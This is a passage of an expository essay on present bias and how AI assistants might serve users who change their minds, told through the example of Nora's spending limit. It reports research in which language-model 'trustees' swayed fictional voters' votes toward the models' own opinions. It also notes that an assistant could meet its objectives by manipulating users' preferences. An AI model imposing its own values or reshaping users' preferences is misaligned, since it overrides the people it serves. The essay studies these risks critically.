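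The criterion would rank the weekend higher if it were worth more than 13.3, but then Nora would choose it tonight anyway. If the steps were days, the weekend would have to be worth more than 420, because the criterion allows for every sequence of decisions she might face, and more days leave room for more temptations. Bernheim and Rangel accept that with short time steps the criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving. It gives an assistant no reason for or against refusing Nora tonight.

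To let the criterion settle more cases, they suggest excluding mistakes, which they define as choices made while misperceiving the options and contradicted by choices made without that misperception. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and are hit by traffic from the right. If Nora has forgotten that her rent is due tomorrow, her request tonight may be a mistake in this sense, and the assistant can check by asking her what she thinks her balance is.

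Another suggestion is to count only decisions that settle a whole plan at once. Under this rule, the best plan for someone who can divide money freely between dates is the one she preferred at the first date. This is weak support for last week's Nora, because the earliest self's preference prevails only for lack of competing evidence. Nobody can choose their own past, so her later choices don't show how she would then rank plans with different pasts.

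An assistant could compromise by serving the preferences Nora would endorse on reflection, but somebody would have to specify what she would know, how long she would think and what mood she would be in. She would also have to decide how much weight to give each of her conflicting views. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's distinction between local utilities, which express a person's values at one time, and global utilities, which also give some weight to her values at other times and should guide her decisions. Tonight Nora prefers the jacket by 1, and last week she preferred the weekend by 1.5. If she puts both figures on the same scale, the jacket wins only if tonight's view gets more than 60% of the weight.

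Asking her in advance which view should count doesn't settle the matter either. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is another choice made while the reward is still distant, so it can't show that such choices are the better guide.

The assistant may also influence what Nora endorses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that changing people's preferences will often be optimal under standard objectives. An assistant could then succeed by persuading Nora to endorse whatever is easiest to provide. Kanwal and Tran, who distinguish a person's immediate wants from their goals, commitments and values, therefore want both reflective endorsement and protection against manipulation.

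### The argument that present bias is a mistake

Many behavioural economists would side with last week's Nora. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reconstruct the reasoning behind this position in order to criticise it. They draw especially on Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who wrote *Nudge*. Applied to the spending limit, the argument goes:

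1. The assistant should make Nora better off by her own judgement, not by anyone else's.
2. Last week she ranked the weekend above the jacket, and tonight she ranks the jacket above the weekend.
3. Nothing has changed except the date, and the date on which she chooses is not a reason to prefer either.
4. At least one of her choices is therefore a mistake. She would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
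5. Without such mistakes, she would have a single consistent ranking.
6. This ranking is last week's, because temptation distorts choices made close to a reward.
7. The assistant therefore serves her own judgement by keeping the limit.

If the argument works, the assistant would be helping Nora do what she wants by keeping the limit, much as if it had corrected a price she misread. This differs from rationing a child's chocolate, where the parent overrules something the child really does want.

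### Does last week's self have more authority?

If a person's choice today conflicts with the one she made last week, and one of the two is a mistake, it might be last week's. Bernheim and Rangel describe two positions that fit her behaviour equally well. One is that people judge best in advance, when temptation can't affect them. The other is that people can appreciate a reward properly only in the moment, and think about it too abstractly beforehand.

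Choices made in advance have biases too. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch. Both groups had the same delivery time, so hunger at the time of choosing affected the choice. Nora's limit might similarly depend on whether she set it just after opening a credit card bill.

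One could reply that Nora prefers the jacket only tonight and the weekend at every other time. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) propose treating the person at each date as a separate self, rescaling each self's utilities so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, and adding the scores. With two options, this amounts to a vote. Last week's Nora and next week's Nora prefer the weekend and tonight's Nora prefers the jacket, so the weekend wins by two to one.

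But the same method is biased against early pleasures. Earlier selves look forward to later pleasures, but Peitler and Schlag assume in their benchmark version that later selves don't care about past ones. If Nora had a fixed sum to spend over three weeks, and her enjoyment rose in proportion to her spending, a pleasure in the third week would count for 2.5 times as much as the same pleasure in the first. Peitler and Schlag leave open whether people really are indifferent to their past.

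They also use this indifference to criticise the long-run criterion. Someone with β and δ both equal to 1 can have the same treat this week or next week. This week's self is indifferent, and next week's self prefers to have it next week. Waiting is therefore better for one self and worse for none, but the two plans are equally good under the long-run criterion.

Evidence beyond the two conflicting choices gives last week's view better support. Bernheim and Rangel cite neuroscience findings that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasting of rewards when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. These findings give a reason to distrust choices made near the cues that goes beyond a preference for planning. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes models in which such cues temporarily give a short-run self more control, and notes that a welfare criterion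 may treat the resulting choices as mistakes. We would need similar evidence about Nora, beyond her reversal, to show that she is mistaken about the jacket.

### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

Infante and colleagues make the deeper objection that a person who makes no reasoning errors might still lack a consistent ranking. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but they know of nothing in economics or the theory of rational choice that guarantees these facts determine which he should prefer. If the facts don't settle it, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and self-control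 can't help him choose because he has no conclusion to act on.

The same could be true of Nora. She may know everything relevant about the jacket and the weekend, and there may still be no fact about how much enjoyment tonight is worth giving up for enjoyment next week. In that case, an assistant that claimed to have found her true preference would have invented it. Infante and colleagues argue that behavioural economists implicitly picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, though no psychological theory explains how that inner agent would reason. The reflective system of two-system theories can't simply take the inner agent's place, because it evolved later than the impulsive system and may mostly support that system's decisions rather than be able to make every decision alone.

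Defenders reply that they need only evidence about the person's other attitudes, not an inner agent. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each one, we can conclude that she would be more consistent if she stopped. This is a good reply when such evidence exists, but consistency alone is not enough, because Nora would be just as consistent if she gave up the limit as if she gave up the jacket.

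Infante and colleagues also concede that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, and that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. So if Nora has set the same limit five times, broken it each time, and complained the next morning about breaking it, the assistant has a fairly good case for keeping the limit. The case is weak if tonight is the first time.

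### When a plan should give way

The argument for keeping the limit also assumes that nothing has changed except the date. Suppose Nora has just been invited to a job interview tomorrow and has nothing suitable to wear, so the jacket is now worth 13. Last week, she would have valued it at 0.75 × 13 = 9.75, more than the weekend's 9. She would have allowed the purchase if she had known about the interview, so lifting the limit serves her earlier preferences as well as her current ones.

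In this example, Nora's preferences tonight and last week conflict only if the jacket is worth between 9 and 12 to her. Below 9, she doesn't want it even tonight, and above 12, she would have wanted it last week too. But the assistant can't observe how much the jacket is worth to her, and someone who is tempted can usually think of a reason this jacket is special.

Even an assistant that accepts the long-run criterion may do best to lift the limit whenever Nora asks. Suppose most of her requests are for things worth 10 now, but some are for things worth 20, and the money would otherwise buy something worth 12 later. Granting an ordinary request loses her 2, and granting an important one gains her 8. If the assistant can't tell them apart, granting every request is better than refusing every request if more than one in five is important. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*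 scores interventions this way, by how well off people end up given how they actually behave. The long-run criterion therefore specifies what to value, but doesn't by itself justify a strict limit.

Nora could settle much of this when she sets the limit, by saying what counts as an exception and whether she may lift the limit herself. The assistant would then have her permission to refuse her, though this wouldn't prove that last week's preferences are the right ones.

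### Agents that choose in the person's place

In the examples so far, Nora could argue with the assistant. An agent that books, buys or invests on its own also needs an attitude to delay and to risk, and its developers must decide whether it should copy hers. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes agents that act as the user's proxy from agents that are off-the-shelf tools. There is more reason for a proxy to share the user's attitudes, while a tool can come with attitudes its developer has chosen. Developers also have a stake in the agent's attitude to risk, since they may be liable if a reckless agent causes losses.

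Present bias is a poor thing to copy, even by Nora's own standards when she delegates. If she instructs an agent today about decisions that begin next week, she values each plan at

β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

When a person chooses between spending plans that start in the future, her present bias, β, multiplies the value of every outcome equally, so it doesn't affect which plan she prefers. She wants an agent that discounts only by δ, her long-run discount factor. An agent with her β would revise the plan each week and overspend as she does, which is what she wanted to avoid. She would want it to share her present bias only in decisions about today.

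This argument doesn't apply to risk. If Nora dislikes gambles, she will usually dislike them next month too, so there is a better case for copying her. But attitudes to risk can also be inconsistent. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow both preferences.

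Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for correcting such patterns in cases like a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits a model to the patient's earlier survey answers, removes the parts that represent distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses, and chooses with what remains. An AI agent could do the same. However, when the statistician Leonard Savage gave answers to the Allais problem that broke his own axioms, he decided for himself to change the answers. An agent that corrected its user's preferences without asking would be making that decision for them.

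In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well people can get an agent to choose as they would. Their 267 participants, all US adults, chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's choices and another copy the instructions. They compared what both copies chose in 13 new problems with the person's own choices.

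The agent given a person's past choices matched 74% of their new choices, and the agent given written instructions matched 71%. Two past choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. Instructions written by an AI that had faced the same task worked about as well as the full set of choices, so the problem was mostly in how people wrote theirs. The advantage of past choices was larger for people whose choices showed more Allais-type patterns. But a quarter of participants did better with instructions, and people were not significantly better than chance at picking the agent that suited them.

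The difference of three percentage points is small, and the score rewards an agent for copying mistakes as well as preferences. The experiment shows how people can convey their attitudes to risk, but not whether they would want an agent to correct those attitudes. For present bias, instructions may have an advantage that this test couldn't detect, because Nora can write down a limit she has never kept.

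### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists debate a similar question about representatives. A delegate does what the voters would do, whereas a trustee uses their own judgement about what is best for the voters. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked language models to play both roles for 100 fictional American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o wrote.

As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that voter in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores, with an adjustable discount on later periods, and took the option with the higher total as the vote. In another version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score for each option. The researchers also recorded how each model voted when it had no voter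 to represent.

On policies where experts disagree, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own opinion:

| Model | Delegate's agreement with the model's own vote | Long-term trustee's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average. The change was very uneven. Agreement with the model rose from 19% to 62% among Republican voters but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats.

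On five topics with a broad expert consensus, including vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees mostly moved towards that consensus. Support for restricting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But both results may come from trustees voting more like the model, because every model's own opinion already matched the experts' on all five topics. The experiment can't show whether a trustee would follow the experts where the model disagreed with them. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well.

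The trustee also did more than remove present bias. The long-run criterion keeps Nora's valuations of 10 and 12 and changes only the discount on the later one. Such a trustee would replace both numbers with its own estimates. If it placed little value on fashion, it would reject the jacket even if Nora had no present bias. Developers who want an assistant to serve long-term interests should therefore get the valuations from users and tell them which weights the assistant applies.

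### Fiduciary duty and company rules

Lawyers, doctors and trustees have long made choices for people who can't supervise them closely. They are fiduciaries, which means they legally owe those people loyalty and care. Benthall and Shekman explain how these duties might apply to AI systems, though the law on this is still unsettled.

Loyalty to the user rules out some objectives. If the assistant's maker earns a commission on the jacket, the assistant must not let that affect its answer to Nora. Scholars have proposed duties for AI assistants that include avoiding conflicts of interest, being open about what the system optimises, and asking the user for enough input.

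Fiduciary law is less clear about whether to act as a delegate or a trustee, because its detailed duties vary by profession. Investment advisers must carry out their clients' instructions well. People who manage trusts must follow the prudent investor rule, which replaces the beneficiaries' individual tastes with a general standard based on financial theory. An assistant that enforces a limit Nora set herself acts more like an investment adviser, while one that sets the limit for her acts more like someone managing a trust.

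One justification for these duties is that no contract can cover everything, so the duties stand in for the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had negotiated every detail. This reasoning can help an assistant decide when to make exceptions. Nora's instruction didn't mention job interviews, so the assistant would try to work out what she would have said about them last week, rather than apply the limit literally or drop it because she now asks it to.

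AI companies' rules for their models mix several of these objectives. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its Claude models should consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and judge whether someone relies on them too much by whether that person would endorse the reliance on reflection. But they should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and generally favour autonomy when a legal activity is dangerous only to the person who chooses it. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says that the assistant should help users rather than flatter them or always agree. Under rules like these, an assistant would probably remind Nora about the weekend and then buy the jacket, unless she had told it to hold firm.

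## Helping a person who will change their mind

An assistant that has decided to serve Nora's long-run interests still has to compare plans by what she would do under each one, because she may start the plan that looks best on paper and then drop it. It can also change the deadline, the options or the timing of rewards. Most work on how to do this is theory and simulation. The evidence from real people mainly concerns commitment contracts and coaching.

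### A task that can wait until tomorrow

Suppose Nora has ten days to fill in a tax form. The effort of filling it in lowers her utility by 10, and worry lowers it by 1 for each day she puts it off. Her β is 0.8 and her δ is 1.

On any day before the last, filling in the form now carries a burden of 10, while leaving it until tomorrow seems to carry a burden of 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9. If Nora is naive, she leaves it, fully expecting to do it tomorrow, and makes the same comparison the next morning. She fills it in on day 10, and her total burden is 19, with 9 from the delay and 10 from the form.

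In general, if the task costs c and a day's delay costs x, a naive person waits whenever x + βc is less than c, which means

x < (1 − β)c.

Here the threshold is 2, and the daily cost is only 1.

A sophisticated Nora works backwards from the deadline. On day 10 she must act. On day 9 she would wait, since that seems to cost 9. On day 8 she knows that waiting means two days' delay, which seems to cost 1 + 0.8 × (1 + 10) = 9.8, so she would still wait. On day 7 waiting means three days' delay and seems to cost 10.6, so she would act. She would also act on day 4 and day 1, by the same reasoning starting from day 7 instead of day 10. She therefore does the form on day 1, at a cost of 10.

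The assistant could move the deadline:

| Last possible day | Naive Nora pays | Sophisticated Nora pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 10 |
| 9 | 18 | 12 |
| 8 | 17 | 11 |
| 7 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Each day taken off the deadline saves the naive person 1 unit. But moving the deadline from day 10 to day 9 makes the sophisticated person worse off, because the days on which she would act become 3, 6 and 9, so she waits until day 3.

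The assistant could instead raise the daily cost of waiting, for example with a fee. A daily cost above 2 makes a naive Nora act at once. A smaller increase does harm, because at 1.9 a day she still waits until day 10 and her total cost rises to 27.1. A late fee also has to be larger if it appears on next month's bill than if she pays it tonight. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, retell the economist George Akerlof's story of a parcel he kept meaning to post. In their version the cost of delay comes later, so β shrinks it too, and the threshold rises to (1/β − 1)c, or 2.5 for Nora's form.

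### Task graphs

Kleinberg and Oren represent projects like this as task graphs. Each node is a state of progress, and each arrow is an action with a cost. At every node, the person counts the cost of the next arrow in full and multiplies all later costs by β. She picks the path that seems to have the lowest total cost, takes one step along it, and then compares the paths again. If there is a reward at the goal, she multiplies its value by β too, and gives up if every remaining path seems to cost more than this discounted reward.

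In one of their examples, a student on a three-week course has to complete two projects. A week with no project takes 1 unit of effort, a week with one takes 4, and a week with both takes 9. Passing is worth 16 units, and her β is 0.5. In week one, she plans to do no project that week and one in each of the other two, which feels like 1 + 0.5 × (4 + 4) = 5 units of effort. In week two, doing one project now and the other next week feels like 6 units, while leaving both until next week feels like 5.5, so she leaves them. In week three, the two projects take 9 units and passing feels worth only 8, so she drops out.

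The teacher can prevent this by requiring the first project by the end of week two, which deletes one node from the graph. The student then does one project in each of the last two weeks, for a total effort of 9 and a reward of 16.

Procrastination does far more damage when the task grows. Suppose Nora's form takes 10 units of effort on day 1 and 20% more each day, and she doesn't worry about it in between. Waiting always seems slightly easier, because tomorrow's effort feels like 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of today's, and by day 10 the form takes 52 units. The effort grows exponentially with the number of days. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any graph in which a naive person wastes effort on this scale must contain a large copy of this structure, a long chain of chances to finish now or put it off. An assistant looking for the worst risks in someone's plans should look for such chains.

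They also prove that as β runs from 0 to 1, people take at most as many different paths as the graph has arrows. The assistant therefore doesn't always need a precise estimate of β. For the original tax form, a naive person delays to the end if β is below 0.9 and acts at once if it is above, so the assistant only needs to know whether her β is above or below 0.9.

### Removing options and adding rewards

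A deadline can get a person to finish a task when a larger reward would not. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) describes Alice, whose family will pay her €1 to wash a car that gets dirtier every day. Washing it on day i costs her i/50, and she values future costs and rewards at a third of their size (β = 1/3). She puts it off every day and gives up on day 50. A larger payment only prolongs the delay, because she can still earn it tomorrow. A deadline on day 16 gets her to wash the car, since doing so then costs 0.32 and the euro feels worth 0.33. A deadline on day 17 is too late, because the cost has risen to 0.34.

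Removing options that a person would never take can harm her, because she sometimes needs them to get started. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin believing that she will work hard enough to become a concert player. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that playing well is worth 24 to her, her β is 0.5, and a month of beginner's lessons takes 4 units of effort. After that she can take an intensive course, which takes 14, or two relaxed terms, which take 6 and 11. At the start, the intensive route seems to take 4 + 7 = 11 and the relaxed one 12.5. The reward feels worth 12, so she starts, meaning to take the intensive course. A month later that course would take 14, which is too much, but the relaxed terms now seem to take 6 + 5.5 = 11.5, so she chooses them. She ends up 3 better off. If an assistant had removed the intensive course, she would never have started.

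Rewards that nobody collects work in a similar way. In another of Albers and Kraft's examples, Alice's family offers her €10 to wash the car, which costs her 1 in this example, and then clean her room, which costs 6. Beforehand, this seems worth doing, because the later gain feels worth (10 − 6)/3, or about 1.33, which is more than the cost of washing the car. Once she has washed it, cleaning the room costs 6 and the money feels worth only 3.33, so she stops, and the family gets a clean car without paying her.

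Albers and Kraft show that it is NP-complete to decide whether removing options can get the person to the goal for a given reward, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Unless P = NP, no fast method can even guarantee a reward within a factor of √n/4 of the smallest one that works, where n is the number of nodes in the graph. For 400 nodes, that is a factor of 5. Placing rewards along the way is harder still. Deciding whether the designer can get the person to the goal without giving out any reward is NP-complete, so under the same assumption no fast method can guarantee any approximation.

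These are worst cases. The assistant can easily check a particular design by simulating the person's walk through the graph, and when a project has only a few possible deadlines, it can try them all.

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version in which the person also has to complete certain required tasks. Belova and colleagues introduced this version in *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024), which treated deleting options and adding them as separate problems. The new paper allows both and looks for the fewest changes needed. In its example, an engineer called Bob would skip a demanding evaluation that his manager, Alice, considers essential. If she only blocks his shortcut, he switches to another easy route that also avoids the evaluation, so she also has to add an easy link from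 that route back to the evaluation. Bob sets off on the route, and when he reaches the link, the evaluation seems like the easiest option.

The problem stays hard even on graphs that are almost trees. Belova and colleagues give a method that is fast when the graph is tree-like and the possible routes have few different total costs. They argue that people's plans tend to be simple in this way. An assistant could help by rating effort coarsely, say from 1 to 5, which would reduce the number of possible totals. But the required tasks in the example are Alice's, not Bob's, and Bob's total cost rises from 22 to 31. An assistant working for Bob would need a reason of Bob's own to do this.

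### Splitting the work and the reward

Breaking a task into steps can help without taking anything away. Suppose a task costs 10 and brings a reward of 12 at the end. In one piece, only people with a β of at least 10/12, or 0.83, will do it. If the assistant splits it into two equal steps, the limit falls to 0.71. A small step costing 2.9 followed by one costing 7.1 lowers it to 0.59. The beginning should be easy because the person still has most of the work ahead of her, which leaves little of the reward to look forward to. With k steps of the best sizes, Kleinberg and Oren show that the lowest β that suffices is

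1 − (1 − cost/reward)^(1/k),

which is 0.45 for three steps. Each step then requires the same β, so nobody starts and gives up halfway. *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023) extends this to task graphs, where splitting one action has the same effect as weakening the person's present bias towards that action alone.

*Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) derives a formula for how much a naive β–δ discounter does each day on work that can be done in any amount, such as exercising for 30 hours in a month. It assumes that effort rises faster than the amount done in a day. For example, suppose a writer has two days to reach a page goal and gets a reward of 100 at the end. Each day's effort is the square of the pages written, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Given a goal of 12 pages, she writes 4 on the first day and plans 8 for the second. She discounts the second day's effort from 64 to 32,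 so the total feels like 16 + 32 = 48, and the reward feels worth 50. The next day, the 8 pages feel like the full 64 while the reward still feels worth 50, so she quits. The highest goal she will reach is about 10.6 pages.

If the assistant splits the reward into 50 for each day, she writes 5 pages a day, 10 in total, so the single reward works slightly better. If δ is 0.8, split rewards work better, and she writes 8.94 pages instead of 8.85. Akagi and Kurashima find the same sensitivity to δ over 100 days, for values of β and δ in the range field studies report. A lower δ also makes people more likely to abandon work halfway. Most earlier papers had set δ to 1.

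Under hyperbolic discounting, by contrast, Akagi, Kim and Kurashima (2025) found in *A Continuous-time Tractable Model for Present-biased Agents* that splitting the period and the reward more finely always increases progress. In *A Tractable Continuous-Time Model for Designing Interventions for Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Akagi, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended this result to a broader family of discount functions and showed that equal periods with equal rewards are best.

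The models also make different predictions about goals set deliberately out of reach. With β–δ discounting, such a goal can get more work out of a person than any goal she could achieve, especially if β is low and δ is high, but in the 2025 hyperbolic model it never does. Akagi and Kurashima warn that repeated failure may damage people's confidence and their trust in whoever sets the goals, and that the most present-biased people would lose most. Nobody has yet tested which model gives better schedules for real people. Until someone does, it seems sensible to use small, frequent rewards for goals the person can reach, since this is best in the hyperbolic models and did little harm in the two-day example.

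### An assistant that the person can overrule

Deleting an option takes a choice away from Nora. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies help that leaves every choice open. At each step, the machine proposes an action. The person sees the proposal and either lets it happen or overrides it with an action of her own. Overriding takes some effort, which is the only reason she delegates.

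In their model, the person is optimistic about the machine, and assumes that after this step it will do whatever she would do. Let V be the value she now places on taking her own favourite action, and Q the value of accepting the proposal and then continuing as she likes. If the override cost is h, overriding is worth V − h, so she overrides only when

V − Q > h.

In the restaurant walk, the machine has a much better chance of helping if it acts while the temptation is far away. Using the earlier made-up distances, suppose k is 1, the doughnut is worth 1 and the café is worth 1.6. At the corner by the doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at 0.1 more than the café, so she will let the machine walk her past only if overriding it would reduce her utility by more than that. At the start, she values the café at 0.123 by the direct route and 0.107 by the detour, so she will accept the detour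 if overriding the machine would reduce her utility by more than about 0.016.

In the paper's version, the machine drives the person to a vegan restaurant. It knows the map and the rewards, but not k or the override cost. It starts with 2,000 candidate people, one for each combination of 400 values of k and five override costs, and works out in advance how each would respond to a proposal. Whenever the real person accepts or overrides a proposal, the machine drops the candidates who would have done otherwise. It then plans by simulating possible journeys with the remaining candidates.

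With k at 2 or above, three things can happen:

| Override cost | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | The person overrides the machine whenever they disagree, and eats doughnuts |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The person accepts a detour two steps longer and reaches the restaurant |
| Above 0.4 | The person lets the machine drive straight past the doughnut shop |

In the middle range, the machine first tried the direct route, but the person overrode it, and the machine took the detour on later trips. With k at 0.5 or below, both chose the direct route, so there were no overrides. The thresholds depend on the size of the rewards on this map, so they wouldn't apply to a real car.

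All the people were simulated, and their optimism that the machine would follow their wishes is a strong assumption. A real person who noticed that the car always avoided doughnut shops might stop expecting it to follow her wishes and override it at the first turn. The machine also modelled everyone as a hyperbolic discounter, so it couldn't have inferred that someone simply likes doughnuts.

In another experiment by Çelikok and colleagues, a food-gathering task, the machine's estimate of how risky the moves were was wrong and the person's was right. The machine learned from the overrides to do almost as well as the person alone. It improved because each override carried a penalty for the machine, not because it identified the error in its estimate. Overrides can therefore protect people from a wrong machine, but only if overriding is easy. Someone who finds it very hard to override will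 accept bad proposals as readily as good ones. A developer who adds confirmation screens to discourage overrides will see more people accept the proposals, even if the proposals are no better.

### What has worked with real people

Commitment contracts have been tried in the field for two decades. In 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported on a Philippine bank that offered 710 customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until it reached a date or balance they chose. 28% opened one, and after a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

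Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who did not. If the whole effect came from those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points on average, a large effect on a small and probably unusual group. We would expect low take-up if most people are nearly naive.

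Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) shows that people who do sign a commitment contract may still break it. Her participants, also in the Philippines, chose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing a payment. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% defaulted and paid the penalty. John argues that many chose penalties too small to change their behaviour. Raising the daily cost of Nora's form to 1.9 has the same problem.

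Another approach is to bring the distant value of an action forward, so that the person gets it when she acts. Falk Lieder and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement*, have a computer calculate the long-run value of each state and award points for each step:

points = value of the next state − value of the present state.

While the tax form is undone, the best total Nora can still get is −10, so that state is worth −10. Once she has done it, the state is worth 0. She therefore gets 10 points for doing the form and none for waiting. With these points, doing it now gives −10 + 10 = 0, and waiting gives −1. Even someone who ignored the future completely would do it on day 1, so the assistant doesn't need to know β. The points add up to the same total along any route from start to finish, so they don't change which route is best for a patient person.

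Across four experiments, Lieder and colleagues found that people made better decisions, procrastinated less and finished more work on time. But the method needs the right long-run values and people who care about the points roughly as much as the effort. If 10 points feel like 4, postponing the form will again seem worthwhile.

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) compared a fully automated AI coaching programme with human coaching for adults who were overweight and had prediabetes. The trial randomly assigned 368 people, and the automated programme used a phone app and a connected scale, according to HealthDay's *AI diabetes prevention program yields similar results as human led program* (2025). *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention App Provides Similar Results to Human-Led Program* (Gamble, 2025)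 reports that 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group met the trial's targets, which combined weight loss, physical activity and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months.

ConscienHealth's *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025) reports that 93% of the group using the AI app started the programme and 64% completed it, compared with 83% and 50% of the group with human coaches. The extra completions didn't lead more people to meet the targets. The article also repeats caveats from the journal's editorial: the participants were fairly motivated and good with technology, the human coaches had to work remotely because of COVID, and the trial didn't measure who went on to develop diabetes. Since the trial compared two kinds of coaching, it can't show how much either helped, or whether the app worked by countering present bias.

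### When the help does harm

Suppose the assistant believes that Nora's β is 0.8 and adds a fee of 1.5 a day, so that each day's delay costs her 2.5. If the assistant is right, she does the tax form on day 1 and never pays the fee. If her β is really 0.7, her threshold is 3, so a daily cost of 2.5 is too low to make her act. She puts the form off until day 10, and her total cost is 32.5, compared with 19 if she had had no help.

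A strict deadline on day 1 would work for any β, but it can block a justified change of plan. Suppose Nora wakes up with flu, so doing the form that day would cost her 30. She would still have to do it to meet the deadline. With the fee instead, and a β of 0.8, she waits a day, recovers, does the form, and pays 12.5.

The assistant can limit both risks by combining the fee with a deadline on day 3. With flu she still pays 12.5, and if the assistant is wrong about β she pays at most 15. It could also let her postpone the form freely if she asks a day ahead. When she decides a day ahead, she compares 0.8 × 10 = 8 with 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 and has no reason to postpone. This works for any β because both costs are in the future. It wouldn't help with sudden flu, but it would let her reschedule around a hospital appointment.

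A firm that sells a commitment may also profit when the customer fails to keep it. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a naive customer with a β of 0.5 and an income of 1 to spend over three periods. A firm offers a contract that pays 0.30 in the first period and then a choice between nothing in the second period and 1.85 in the third, or 0.30 in the second and 0.09 in the third. The customer signs expecting to wait for the 1.85, but takes the 0.30 when the second period comes, and the firm keeps 0.32 of the income. Gottlieb and Zhang find that competition and long contracts remove most of the harm from present bias in spending, but not if firms don't know how present-biased each customer is, or if customers can sign with several firms at once. A company whose assistant sells such plans should have to show how many of its customers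 keep to them.

The person can also stop using the assistant. Suppose it would save a naive Nora 2 a week for the next ten weeks. She doesn't count these savings, because she expects to behave well without help. If it blocks something she wants tonight, she thinks she loses nothing by deleting it except the effort of doing so. A sophisticated Nora with the same β would count the savings at 0.8 × 20 = 16 and probably keep it. So the people who most underestimate their present bias are the most likely to drop an assistant that gets in their way. For them, an early detour that they barely notice may do more good over a year than a strict limit that they delete in the first week. When nothing tempting is near, an assistant can also show Nora a record of what she planned and what she did, which gives her some evidence of what she would lose by deleting it.

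## Fitting help to limited attention and slow reactions

Even if a plan accounts for all of Nora's changes of mind, it can fail because a message reaches her two seconds late or because she approves something without reading it. The assistant therefore also has to decide when to speak, how much to say, and how large a change to propose.

### Warnings that arrive in time

In most of the models so far, a person takes in a message instantly. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) models how long a spoken warning takes to have an effect and how long the effect lasts. The comprehension time is how long the warning has to run before the listener knows what to do. The reaction delay is the time between knowing what to do and starting to do it. The follow-through time is how long the listener keeps doing it before returning to what they would have done without the warning. Hsu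 and colleagues measure time in words, at about 0.3 seconds a word, and set the reaction delay to two words, or 0.6 seconds.

Suppose a driver is doing 30 metres per second and hasn't noticed a car merging from the right:

| Warning | Driver knows what to do after | Starts slowing after | Distance covered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down!" | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 36 m |
| "There is a car merging from your right, slow down" | 3.0 s | 3.6 s | 108 m |
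| "Slow down, there is a car merging from your right" | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 36 m |

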